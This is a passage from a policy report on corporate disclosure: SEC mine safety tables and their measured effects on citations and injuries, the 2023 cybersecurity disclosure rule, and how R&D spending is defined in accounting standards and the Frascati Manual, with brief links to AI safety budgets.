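MSHA must inspect underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. An inspector who finds a violation of a safety standard issues a citation, which can carry a fine, and can order miners out of a dangerous area. Item 104 of Regulation S-K, the SEC rule that implements Section 1503, requires a company to attach a record of these events to every quarterly and annual report. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014), a law firm's guide, sets out what the company must list for each mine:

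- "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those that could contribute significantly to a hazard;
- orders that MSHA issued because the operator had not fixed an earlier violation in time;
- citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure" to comply, and violations that MSHA classed as flagrant;
- imminent danger orders;
- the total value of the penalties MSHA proposed;
- deaths;
- any notice that the mine has a pattern of serious violations;
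- legal cases before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears disputes between operators and MSHA.

Companies must disclose their mine safety records whether or not the information is material to investors. Berkshire Hathaway owns coal mines through its electricity business and clay and limestone pits through its brick company. Its table for 2014 listed 47 significant and substantial violations at the underground Bridger mine in Wyoming, one imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed penalties. Berkshire had nothing to report for most of the brick company's pits. Under the ordinary materiality test from *TSC*, a company with almost $200 billion in revenue would hardly have had to mention $219,000 in penalties.

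Companies also have to report citations they are contesting. Even if MSHA or the commission later dismisses a citation, it stays in the table for the period when the company received it, though the company can explain the dismissal in a footnote. Operators therefore can't keep citations out of their filings by contesting them, but the totals include some citations that turn out to be wrong.

A US company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days after MSHA issues an imminent danger order or notifies the company of a pattern of serious violations. Inspectors issue imminent danger orders when they find a condition that could well kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. The condition need not threaten the whole mine. One inspector issued an order because he had seen a miner standing on top of a haul truck without fall protection, according to the trade magazine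 North American Mining. The company must give the date, the type of order and the mine's name and location, and it must file even if MSHA cancels the order within the four days.

Outsiders can check these filings against MSHA's website, which they could not do with the environmental spending figures under Item 101. SEC staff once asked a company why its table showed a smaller penalty than the one MSHA had published. The company replied that MSHA had assessed the penalty in two different calendar years. Crowell & Moring reviewed the SEC staff's correspondence with companies from January 2010 onwards and found very few other complaints about the substance of the disclosures.

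The same review shows that before the Act, SEC staff commonly asked mining companies for more detail on the capital expenditure and safety programmes behind their compliance. Section 1503 did not make those details a required disclosure, so a mining company still has to discuss the cost of safety only where it is material under the SEC's general rules.

### Citations, injuries and output after 2010

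Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC ("filers") with mines whose owners do not, from 2002 to 2013. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. Suppose both groups began with 10 citations per 100 hours of inspection, and after the Act the filers' mines dropped to 7 and the others to 8. Without the rule, the filers' mines would have dropped to roughly 8 too, so the estimated effect is a 12.5% reduction, from 8 to 7. The comparison also accounts for permanent differences between individual mines, such as whether a mine is underground.

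The rule covered 151 mine-owning companies. They had an average of 24 mines each, but half had three or fewer. Only a third were mainly in mining, and many of the rest were manufacturers or utilities. The citation data covered 2,726 of these companies' mines and 23,533 other mines.

Inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per hour at the filers' mines than the trend at other mines would imply. At the filers' average rate, that is a drop from one citation every 12.5 hours of inspection to one every 14. The result was similar when the researchers counted citations per hour worked by miners instead of per hour of inspection, so a change in the length of inspections probably doesn't explain it.

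Fewer citations don't necessarily mean fewer violations. Inspectors who knew that investors would see serious citations might have recorded some serious violations as minor, and managers had more reason to argue with inspectors before they wrote a citation. But if inspectors had mainly been downgrading violations, minor citations should have risen or stayed level. They fell by about 6%, while the serious citations that companies must disclose fell by about 21%. Christensen and colleagues accept that the gap could reflect some leniency by inspectors, but the two estimates were not statistically distinguishable.

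Injuries are better evidence of safety than citations, which an operator may avoid by arguing with the inspector. The researchers counted injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, in mines with five or more full-time workers. These fell by about 13% at the filers' mines relative to the others, or roughly one fewer each year for every 530 full-time miners. The estimate is not very precise, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 21%. An earlier draft by Christensen and colleagues had put the falls in both citations and injuries at about 11%. Operators report injuries to MSHA themselves, so some underreporting is possible, but hiding a serious injury can lead to prison. Section 1503 also gave companies little new reason to hide nonfatal injuries, because their filings list only deaths.

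The improvement seems to have come at the expense of productivity. At the filers' coal mines, tons of coal per hour worked fell by 7.1% relative to other coal mines, in data that begin in 2006. Christensen and colleagues used round numbers to estimate the effect on labour costs. If a miner earns $25 an hour and digs four tons worth $50 each in that time, labour costs 12.5% of revenue. Raising that labour cost by 7.1% would take up another 0.9% of revenue. The working paper's abstract wrongly gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of the four researchers worked, repeats the mistake.

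This 0.9% is the closest thing to a safety spending figure that the rule has produced, and no company reported it. It leaves out any new equipment the mines bought. It would also include any slowdown unrelated to safety, for example if the filers' mines moved into thinner coal seams after 2010.

### How repeating public data could change behaviour

MSHA organised its data by mine, and tracing a mine to its ultimate owner took work. An investor who wanted Berkshire's record had to find out that the Bridger Coal Company ran the Bridger mine, that PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of Bridger Coal, and that Berkshire's energy subsidiary owned PacifiCorp. The investor then had to do the same for every other mine in the group. Few people seem to have tried, since MSHA's site ranked 54,506th in traffic among US websites in November 2015. Analysts and journalists who follow a company already read its SEC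 filings, which since 2010 have listed all its mines in one table.

The rule may also influence managers directly. A company's chief executive and finance chief must certify each quarterly and annual report, so they now see the safety table four times a year. This makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about a dangerous mine, and it helps them compare their company's record with those of rivals.

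Share prices are a partial test of whether investors noticed. Companies filed 206 Form 8-Ks about mine safety between 2010 and 2014. Three-quarters of the 151 companies filed none, while Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought the owner of Upper Big Branch in 2011, filed 35. The researchers dropped more than half of Alpha's filings so that it would not dominate the results. Over the two trading days from each filing, the company's shares did 0.41% worse than the market on average. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, put the shortfall at 0.39%. For a company worth $5 billion, 0.41% is about $20 million, far more than the fines in Berkshire's table.

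The share price drop was larger for coal mines, at 0.77%, and close to zero for other mines. A coal company's shares fell about 2% on its first filing, compared with 0.55% on later ones, which fits the idea that investors were learning something new. But there were only 18 first filings, and both the difference between first and later filings and the overall drop of 0.41% were statistically significant only at the weak 10% level.

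The researchers also looked at 551 imminent danger orders from before the Act, when MSHA posted them on its website but companies did not report them in filings. Share prices barely moved in the five trading days after those orders. After the Act, they fell by an average of 0.70% over the same window. The gap between the two periods' median reactions was 1.15 percentage points in the working paper and 1.4 in Chicago Booth's summary. The Upper Big Branch disaster separates the two periods, which weakens the comparison. Investors who had just seen 29 deaths severely damage a coal company's prospects might have taken danger orders more seriously even without a Form 8-K.

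Mutual funds, which have to publish their holdings, also sold shares. In a quarter with an imminent danger order, a typical fund cut its stake in the company by 0.7% more than usual, and by a further 0.9% if the company had filed a Form 8-K about the order. After a Form 8-K, funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut their stakes by about 16% more than other funds did, though this difference was just short of significance at the 5% level. These funds held only about 0.3% of the average company's shares, and Christensen and colleagues doubt that the fund sales were large enough to explain the whole fall in prices. Some investors may simply have expected more fines and shutdowns.

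### Other explanations for the improvement

Upper Big Branch led to tougher enforcement as well as to Section 1503. From April 2010, MSHA carried out monthly "impact inspections", unannounced visits to mines with poor records or other warning signs. Enforcement that tightened equally everywhere would cancel out in the comparison between filers and other owners, but the filers had more of the mines likely to attract attention. Thirty per cent of their mines were coal mines and 14% were underground, compared with 14% and 6% of other owners' mines, and their average mine had more than three times as many hours of work.

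Christensen and colleagues therefore reweighted the other mines to match the filers' mines on size, whether they produced coal and whether they were underground. The estimated fall in citations shrank to about 8% and the fall in injuries to between 11% and 12%. The loss of productivity shrank to about 6% and was then significant only at the 10% level. The safety results hold up fairly well, but the matching accounted for the size of each mine, not the size of its owner. A company with 50 mines and a head-office safety department might respond faster to a national scandal than a family firm with one small pit, regardless of what either must disclose to investors.

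The matching also took no account of location, which matters after a disaster. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by between 18% and 80%, depending on the type of accident, and output per hour fell by 11%. Safety also improved and output per hour also fell at the filers' mines after 2010, but the changes after disasters involved no disclosure rule. If the filers' mines clustered near Upper Big Branch, the explosion could account for part of the effect that Christensen and colleagues attribute to the filings.

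The best answer to this objection is that the filers' mines did not improve more than the others after an earlier disaster, in 2006. In January of that year, two accidents in West Virginia, the worse of them at the Sago mine, killed 14 miners, and that summer Congress passed a mine safety law that applied to every owner. Newspaper coverage and internet searches about mine safety jumped, as they did in 2010. Yet citations and injuries followed similar trends in both groups from 2002 to 2009. If public companies generally responded more to disasters, the difference should have appeared after the 2006 accidents. The two episodes are not a perfect match, though, because Upper Big Branch killed twice as many people and its owner was a public company with a notorious safety record.

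Other explanations for the gap look weaker. Most of it came from improvement at the filers' own mines, so it is less likely that the gap arose because the financial crisis forced private owners to cut back on safety. The filers also did not sell their most dangerous mines more often. They did become about 4% more likely than other owners to close mines with the worst injury records, which protects miners but is a different response from running the same mine more safely.

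The rule probably made mines somewhat safer, though the true effect may well be smaller than 13%. The data stop in 2013, so they can't show whether the effect lasted once the tables became routine. No one appears to have replicated the study with later data, although MSHA's records would allow it. In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a discussion published alongside the study in the same journal, Glaeser and Guay (2017) asked how far the results carry over to the broader question of where and when SEC filings spread information more widely. Christensen and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to private firms, which have no share price to protect. They also don't claim that the rule was worth its cost, because they had no agreed way to weigh injuries against lost output.

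### Proposals to move the data out of quarterly reports

The SEC's current leadership wants shorter filings and has singled out mine safety disclosure, among other items. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Reducing Public-Company Reporting Requirements*, Uyeda (2025) complained that even a public company that has never owned a mine needs internal procedures to confirm each quarter that it has no mine safety information to report. "Exactly how does that benefit investors?" he asked. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Modernizing Securities Regulation* (2026), he suggested moving the data from Form 10-Q to Form 8-K or to Form SD, a separate form for specialised disclosures.

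His complaint is about companies without mines, and the SEC could deal with it by letting them leave the item out. Moving the table would affect the companies that do have mines. Executives don't certify a Form 8-K or a Form SD as they do a quarterly report, and fewer investors are likely to open a specialised form. If Christensen and colleagues are right about why the rule works, moving the numbers somewhere less prominent could weaken it.

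The SEC may not be able to remove the records from companies' periodic reports without an act of Congress. Section 1503 itself requires companies to include them, according to *Mine Safety Disclosure*, the SEC's summary of the rule.

In May 2026 the SEC made a broader proposal that would leave the mine safety item unchanged but let companies replace their quarterly reports with one every six months. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* explains that the new Form 10-S would have the same contents as Form 10-Q, so mine owners that switched would publish the same tables less often. They would still have to report imminent danger orders within four business days. GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026), a law firm's note from September, gave the proposal "a fair chance" of becoming final in 2026 despite many negative comments.

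Section 1503 was cheap to comply with because MSHA's inspectors already created the records on a regular schedule and under fixed standards. No US agency routinely inspects frontier AI developers and issues citations. The nearest equivalents are the incident reports under the California and New York laws, but developers write these themselves and make the first judgment about what counts as an incident. California's public summaries are also to be anonymised, so investors couldn't use them to compare developers. A similar rule for AI would require setting up inspections first.

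## The 2023 cybersecurity rule and its omission of security budgets

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule requires public companies to describe their own defences, because no agency inspects computer security at public companies in general. Mine operators, by contrast, take most of their safety disclosures from government inspectors' records. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires the description once a year, and Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a prompt report after a serious attack. Neither item requires a company to disclose how much it spends on security, although the SEC's 2022 draft would have asked companies whether cyber risk entered their financial planning.

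### What companies must report

The SEC (2023) explained the requirements in *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*, the release that accompanied the final rule. Under Item 106, a company's annual report must describe:

- its processes, "if any", for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them;
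- whether such risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to, and how;
- how the board oversees these risks, and which committee does the work if there is one;
- management's role in handling them, including which managers are responsible, what relevant expertise they have and whether they report to the board.

A company describing its cybersecurity processes should say whether they are part of its wider risk management, whether it hires outside assessors, consultants or auditors, and whether it has a process for identifying risks at its suppliers. It doesn't have to name the outsiders or explain what they do. The words "if any" also mean that a company without such processes doesn't have to say so. Some commenters wanted this disclosure to be required, but the SEC thought investors could infer the absence if a company reported a material cyber risk and then described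 no process for managing it.

Under Item 1.05, a company has four business days to file a Form 8-K after it decides that an incident is material under the *TSC* test. If it finds an intruder on a Monday and concludes on the Friday of the following week that the damage is material, the report is due on the Thursday after that. The company must decide whether the incident is material without unreasonable delay. According to data cited by the SEC, companies in 2021 took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it.

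The report covers the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. That effect can include lost customers and a damaged reputation as well as repair costs. A company may leave out technical details that would impede its response, but it must amend the report when it learns a required fact that was missing. It must also report an attack on a cloud provider holding its data if the attack materially affects the company. The US Attorney General can approve a delay of 30 days, with extensions, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

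### How the question about financial planning disappeared

The SEC's March 2022 proposal listed eight topics under Item 106(b), of which paragraph (b)(8) came closest to covering spending. It would have required a company to disclose whether cyber risk played any part in its strategy, "financial planning, and capital allocation", and if so, what part.

A company could have answered without giving a figure. A bank, for example, might have written that its security chief submits a budget request each autumn and that the board's risk committee reviews it. An investor would have learned something about how the bank sets its security budget, but not how large it is.

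The final rule dropped four of the eight topics. The SEC listed three of them as paragraphs it was not adopting: prevention and detection, continuity and recovery plans, and changes made after earlier incidents. The fourth, (b)(8), was not on that list, but it does not appear in the final text. The SEC also cut a similar question about whether the board considered cyber risk in its business strategy and financial oversight, as one of several changes to make the disclosures less detailed.

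The most likely reasons for dropping (b)(8) are the ones the SEC gave for trimming Item 106(b) as a whole. It agreed with commenters that extensive public detail on how a company plans for, defends against and responds to attacks could help attackers. It also acknowledged that the rule could unintentionally affect how companies manage their security, and said its purpose was "to inform investors, not to influence whether and how companies manage" the risk.

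The concern that disclosure would help attackers applies much more to detection and recovery than to (b)(8), because a hacker gains something from learning that a company has no recovery plan but very little from learning when its security chief asks for money. The concern that disclosure rules would steer how companies behave applies better to (b)(8), since few companies would want to tell investors that they ignore cyber risk when they allocate capital.

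In explaining the final Item 106(b), the SEC did not address whether companies should disclose their security budgets. Some commenters had asked it to make companies quantify their exposure to cyber risk through independent assessments, and one wanted companies to measure their systems against set metrics but did not say which. The SEC declined because nobody had identified a metric that was fit to mandate "at this time", and left companies free to publish their own. These commenters were asking for measures of risk or performance, whereas a security budget is an input that a company can calculate without modeling how likely an attack is.

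A budget rule would have had its own difficulties, because much security spending is a joint cost. If a company pays for an email subscription that includes protection against malicious attachments, it has to decide how much of the fee to count as security spending.

In its economic analysis, the SEC discusses security spending as a possible side effect of the rule. Companies might devote more resources to security so that they have something to disclose, which could make attacks rarer and less harmful. The SEC did not estimate the size of this effect, and Item 106 does not require companies to disclose a figure that investors could use to check it. However, under 2018 guidance that the SEC left in force, companies are expected to cover cybersecurity where relevant in management's discussion of the year's results, so security spending large enough to matter to investors would belong there.

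### The dispute over the final rule

The SEC adopted the rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two. Commissioner Jaime Lizarraga (2023) supported it because no existing disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cybersecurity, so companies could "cherry-pick" what they disclosed about managing it. By the SEC's count, about 73% of domestic companies made some kind of cybersecurity disclosure in 2022, but in different parts of their filings. Most of those that disclosed an incident did not describe how they oversaw cybersecurity risk.

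The majority also argued that when companies disclose an attack late, investors trade at the wrong price in the meantime. The SEC cited a study in which companies' shares did 0.84% worse than comparable shares in the three days after the companies announced a cyberattack, an average loss of $495 million per attack. This drop was about twice the one that followed Form 8-Ks about dangerous mines. Anyone who learns of a breach before the market does, including the hackers, can profit by betting against the shares.

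Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the rule and explained why in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*. She thought the existing guidance was enough, and accused the majority of abandoning financial materiality as the limit on what the SEC can require. She saw Item 106 as a "compliance checklist" from an agency unqualified to write one. She expected companies to spend money on matching their peers' disclosed practices instead of fighting attacks as they saw fit. In support, she quoted a summary of research by the accounting scholar Musaib Ashraf, who had found that after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011, companies' descriptions of the risk became less distinctive and closer to the SEC's own wording.

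One commenter estimated that the proposal would cost up to $523 million initially and $308 million a year after that. The SEC replied that this was probably far too high for the final rule, because most companies already made some disclosures and few would suffer a material breach in any given year. But it admitted that it lacked the data to make a full estimate of its own.

Peirce's greater concern was that criminals would read the filings. The annual descriptions could help them choose targets. After a break-in, attackers could learn from the company's Form 8-K when it noticed the intrusion, how much it knows and how costly the damage is likely to be, and get updates from each amendment. This information would help them set a ransom.

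The research available in 2023 gave this theory little support. One study that the SEC cited found no statistically significant relation between how specific a company's cyber risk disclosure was and whether it later suffered an incident. Another found that disclosures that used terms about processes were less likely to precede a breach announcement than those in more general language. Neither study proves that disclosure is safe, because companies with good defences have more to describe. The SEC cautioned that the new rule called for more detail than the old ones, and that uniform statements might make companies with weak processes easier to spot.

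A security spending total might also help criminals spot weak companies, but it would not show them how to get in. Suppose two hospital chains of similar size report security budgets of $60 million and $15 million. A criminal might try the second chain first, but would still have to find out which software it runs, which of its staff fall for fake emails and whether it keeps backups. A breakdown of the budget would reveal more. If it showed that the chain spent nothing on backups, the criminal would know that locking the chain's files and demanding a ransom had a good chance of working. Even the total might show that a very small company can't afford anyone to watch its network at night.

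### Results since 2023

At first, companies were unsure when to use Item 1.05, and some filed under it while stating that they expected no material impact. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, reminded them that the item was only for material incidents. They could report other incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for news that no other item covers.

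SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups, reports that cyber filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025 compared with 2024, while those under Item 8.01 rose to about 50 after Gerding's statement. The groups conclude that companies report incidents without a special rule. A simpler explanation is that companies moved immaterial incidents to Item 8.01, as Gerding had asked. The counts don't show how many material incidents companies would have reported promptly without a requirement.

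SIFMA and its allies also complain that Item 106 statements have come to describe similar frameworks, reporting lines and committees. They give no data and want the SEC to abolish the rule, but their claim is consistent with Ashraf's finding about the 2011 guidance. They also say the statements help attackers, which is harder to believe if the text is too generic to inform investors. Their best example is that many companies identify the officers responsible for particular security tasks, whom criminals can then impersonate in fake emails.

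The SEC's best-known cybersecurity lawsuit also concerned a company's descriptions of its defences, but was brought under laws that predate the 2023 rule. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had planted malicious code in its updates. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the argument that poor cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that described good password and access practices. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

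The surviving claim depended on internal messages that seemed to contradict the website, much as the case against US Steel depended on the company's own cost estimates. Without such records, it is hard to prove that a general description of good practice is false.

In October 2024 the SEC had also charged four companies breached by the same hackers. According to Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025), a newsletter, the SEC accused Avaya and Mimecast of leaving out material information, and Check Point and Unisys of failing to update their risk warnings after the attack. Peirce and her fellow commissioner Mark Uyeda dissented, writing that the SEC should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime.

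### Calls to simplify or repeal the rule

Uyeda's side now controls the SEC. In January 2026 he suggested simplifying Item 106 and argued that requirements like it are "likely shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". He meant this as a criticism, because he thinks disclosure rules should elicit material facts without influencing what companies do. Someone who mainly wants better security might count the same effect as a success if the new practices are better.

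SIFMA and the other trade groups want the SEC to rescind both items. They cite chair Paul Atkins's refusal in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, and argue that cybersecurity needs no special treatment either. If the SEC keeps Item 106, they want companies to describe only how they build cyber risk into "enterprise risk management and strategy" and how the board oversees it, where material. That would restore part of the old paragraph (b)(8), but not its mention of financial planning and capital allocation. The groups would also limit reportable incidents to those that cause material disruption.

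Item 106 is part of the wider review of Regulation S-K that Atkins has ordered, but the SEC appears to have proposed no change to Item 106 so far.

Knowing a frontier AI developer's total safety budget would do little to help someone attack it. Someone who wants to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards can test it directly, and a reported total of $400 million would not help them choose a prompt. A detailed breakdown could be more dangerous. A small sum for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, might attract thieves, and a missing entry for biological weapons testing might reveal a danger that the developer had not studied. Security concerns are therefore a good reason to keep details of defences out of public filings, but a weak reason to keep the total secret.

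## How research and development spending is counted in accounts and official surveys

The SEC never asked companies for their cybersecurity budgets, but US accounting rules have required companies to report one operating cost by purpose, research and development (R&D), since the 1970s. Companies publish a single audited total, and many also give the Census Bureau a much more detailed breakdown in confidence. The two figures use different definitions of R&D. Anyone who wants AI developers to spend a third of their R&D budgets on safety, as Bengio and colleagues do, has to choose between them.

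### The US accounting standard

Until 1974, American companies could choose how to account for research. Some deducted the cost from profit at once, and others recorded it as an asset and deducted it gradually over several years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, ended this choice that October with its Statement No. 2. The standard is now Topic 730 of the board's rulebook, usually called ASC 730.

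The standard defines research as a "planned search or critical investigation aimed at discovery of new knowledge" that could lead to a new or significantly better product or process. Development turns such knowledge into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. Both end roughly where ordinary production begins. For example, comparing three experimental coatings counts as R&D, but checking finished tins of the chosen coating for defects, fixing a breakdown on the production line, and adapting the coating for one customer do not. The standard also excludes market research and routine improvements to existing products.

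The R&D figure covers wages, materials, outside contractors and a reasonable share of overheads. How equipment is counted depends on whether the company could use it for anything else. If a company buys $400 million of computer chips that will last four years, the yearly cost is $100 million, and if researchers use the chips half the time, about $50 million of that counts as R&D. A machine that is useful for only one experiment counts in full as soon as the company buys it.

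FASB required companies to expense research immediately because companies could rarely tell which projects would pay off. It cited a study in which fewer than 2% of new product ideas and fewer than 15% of development projects succeeded commercially. It considered letting companies capitalise promising projects, but thought managers would judge promise differently and make accounts harder to compare. As a result, the value of successful research hardly appears on a company's balance sheet.

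A company must disclose the total R&D cost charged to expense in each period its income statement covers. It does not have to break down the total by project, product or purpose. Accounting standards do not apply to immaterial items, so a company that does little research can leave the figure out.

Software has its own rules, which make the boundary less clear. A company that sells copies of a program treats the development cost as R&D until the program is technologically feasible, then capitalises further costs until release. A different standard applies to software that a company runs itself, including many online services, and has generally required the company to capitalise much of the coding cost after an early planning stage. FASB revised that standard in 2025. Two AI developers with similar engineers could therefore report somewhat different R&D totals because they deliver their products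 differently.

### Capitalised development under international rules

Most large economies outside the United States use or permit international accounting standards, which treat development differently. Under IAS 38, a company still expenses research at once. But it must record development spending as an asset once it can show that:

- it is technically feasible to finish the product;
- it intends to finish it and to use or sell it;
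- it is able to use or sell it;
- the product will probably bring in money or save it;
- it has the resources to finish;
- it can measure the cost reliably.

If a company can't separate the research phase of a project from the development phase, it has to treat everything as research.

Suppose a company spends $500 million on R&D in a year, including $200 million on development that meets all six conditions. Under US rules, it would generally report an R&D expense of $500 million. Under IAS 38, it would expense $300 million that year and the other $200 million over the life of the product. The reported expenses are not comparable, but a reader can often work out the cash spent because the company must disclose how much it added to its development assets.

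The difference would probably affect some kinds of safety work more than others. A study of how models come to deceive people would count as research under both systems. Work to make a nearly finished model refuse dangerous requests could be part of the cost of completing a product, so a developer in Paris might capitalise it while one in San Francisco expensed it. A safety disclosure rule that referred to "R&D expense" would then produce different figures for the two developers.

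### What the 2024 standard on expenses adds

In November 2024 FASB issued ASU 2024-03, which requires public companies to break down the expense lines in their income statements. For each relevant line, a note to the accounts must show how much was employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory, with a separate category for oil and gas producers. The company describes the remainder in words. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first publish the annual table in early 2028.

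An AI developer with a $9 billion R&D line might then report $3 billion of pay, $500 million of depreciation and $5.5 billion of other costs, which it would describe as mostly rented computing. Investors would learn whether its research depends more on people or on machines. The developer would not have to disclose what either worked on, so moving 200 researchers from safety to a new coding product would not change the table.

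The FASB standard sorts costs by what the company bought, which payroll systems and invoices already record. Sorting them by purpose would mean asking managers what each person and chip was used for. The standard avoids the allocation problem that led the SEC to drop transition spending from its climate footnote, but it does not provide the information needed for a safety rule.

### Companies that report no figure

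Some companies' accounts omit even the single R&D total. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) checked US companies' accounts against patent records and found that 10.5% of the companies that gave no R&D figure had applied for and received patents, a rate 14 times higher than among companies that explicitly reported zero. Researchers often assume that companies with no figure do no R&D. A patent is good evidence that somebody did some inventing, though the spending behind it may have been small or may have come years earlier.

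Some blanks were probably honest judgments about materiality. But Koh and Reeb also looked at what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to find new auditors. Some companies that had left R&D blank began to report it after the change. They presumably had not all just started doing R&D, so the earlier blanks seem to have depended partly on what the auditor would accept. GAO had the same difficulty with environmental spending, but for R&D, researchers could check the accounts against patent records.

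Companies can also report R&D spending as part of a larger figure. Amazon combines its research spending with the cost of running much of its computing in a line called "technology and infrastructure". When SEC staff asked about this line in 2018, when it had a slightly different name, Amazon replied that it did not manage its business by separating out traditional R&D. That may well be true, since the engineers who keep a service running are often the ones who improve it, including at AI developers.

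### Effects on research spending

The 1974 standard changed no company's cash or tax bill, so in theory it should not have affected how much research companies did. The early evidence was mixed. *The Economic Effects of Involuntary Uniformity in the Financial Reporting of R&D Expenditures* (Horwitz and Kolodny, 1980) found that small high-technology companies that had to stop capitalising research cut it relative to similar companies that had always expensed it. *Accounting for Research and Development Costs* (Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott, 1980) looked at larger companies and found no such effect. The two results are compatible because a large company's profit can absorb the extra expense, while a small company might go from a profit to a loss and worry about how its bank would react.

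*The Impact of SFAS No. 2 on Firm Expenditures on Research and Development* (Elliott, Richardson and colleagues, 1984) also found a relative decline in research and development spending among companies that had capitalised it, but these companies tended to be in weaker financial condition, which may have made them cut research anyway. Companies that choose to capitalise costs are often the ones that most need to report higher profits, so a simple comparison between the two groups can't fully separate the effect of the rule from that of being short of money.

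A later change in Britain went in the opposite direction. Before 2005, British companies could either expense or capitalise development, and the switch to international standards made many of them capitalise it. Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin found in *Capitalization vs Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures* that companies forced to move from expensing to capitalising increased their R&D relative to those that had capitalised all along. Together with the American results for small companies, this makes it fairly likely that the accounting treatment affects R&D spending at some firms.

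There is stronger evidence that companies cut research to meet profit targets. If a company is $50 million short of its target in December, cancelling $50 million of research closes the gap immediately, and the lost products won't affect sales for years. *The Effect of Concern about Reported Income on Discretionary Spending Decisions* (Baber, Fairfield and Haggard, 1991) found that the 438 US industrial companies it studied spent significantly less on R&D when their usual level would have stopped them from reporting a profit or an increase in profit. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

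A company's shareholders also seem to affect whether it cuts research spending. Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could turn a fall in profit into a rise by cutting research. They were less likely to do so if institutions such as pension funds held more of their shares. But companies with many institutional owners who traded in and out quickly were more likely to cut.

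None of these studies looked at safety research, but it is an obvious candidate for such cuts because much of it supports no product due for sale next year. Publishing only the R&D total gives it little protection, because a developer could shift $50 million from safety to a product launch without changing the total. A separate safety figure would reveal the shift, but it would also show impatient investors a cost they might want cut, so it isn't clear whether disclosure would push safety spending up or down.

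### The Frascati Manual

Statisticians need a definition that works across countries and for universities and governments as well as companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides one in the *Frascati Manual*, named after the Italian town where experts discussed the first version in 1963. The seventh edition (2015) defines R&D as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge or to devise new applications of it. An activity has to meet five criteria:

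- *novel*: it aims at new findings, which for a company means findings that are new to its industry;
- *creative*: it rests on original concepts or hypotheses, not on routine changes;
- *uncertain*: nobody can be sure of the result, or of the time and money needed to reach it;
- *systematic*: somebody plans it, budgets for it and keeps records;
- *transferable or reproducible*: others could use the results or repeat the work.

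A company can meet the last criterion while keeping its results secret, as long as the knowledge doesn't exist only in one person's head.

The Manual divides R&D into three types. Basic research is done to gain knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research is done to gain new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new or better products and processes. A mathematician who studies why large neural networks learn is doing basic research. If she looks for signs that a network is about to give a false answer, she is doing applied research. If she builds a working detector and tests it in a product, she is doing experimental development.

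Much of the Manual deals with borderline work. An industrial project usually counts as R&D while its primary objective is to make further technical improvements, and stops counting once the design is largely settled and the company is preparing to manufacture or sell the product. A prototype therefore counts while engineers are learning from it, but routine tests do not, even if research staff carry them out. Drug trials in people generally count through the third phase, when a company tests the drug on a large group before approval. Trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance.

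A software project counts as R&D only if finishing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve an uncertainty about how to achieve that advance. Writing a new business application with known methods does not qualify, nor does fixing bugs or adding a feature for users. Many highly paid employees at an AI developer spend most days on work that would not qualify.

Under the Manual, statisticians count people who do several jobs by estimating the share of their working year that goes to R&D. An engineer who spends 30% of her year on research counts as 0.3 of a full-time researcher. Companies can estimate labour costs in the same way. These estimates are only as accurate as the timesheets or guesses behind them, but they are better than counting an employee's whole salary or none of it.

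### Classifying research by purpose

The Manual also sorts research by what it is for, mainly in statistics on government budgets. Its list of objectives includes defence, health, energy, environment and industrial production. Each programme goes under its primary objective, which generally depends on what the funder intends. The 2002 edition gives the example of a study of how possible chemical weapons affect the human body, which has a defence purpose even though its content is medical.

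The list has no heading for safety, and adding one would not be simple, because some safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. OpenAI and other developers have used this method to make models less harmful, and it also made them much more pleasant to use and easier to sell. If spending is classified by the developer's intention, a developer could record the same training run as safety or as product development, as the chemical company could with its furnaces.

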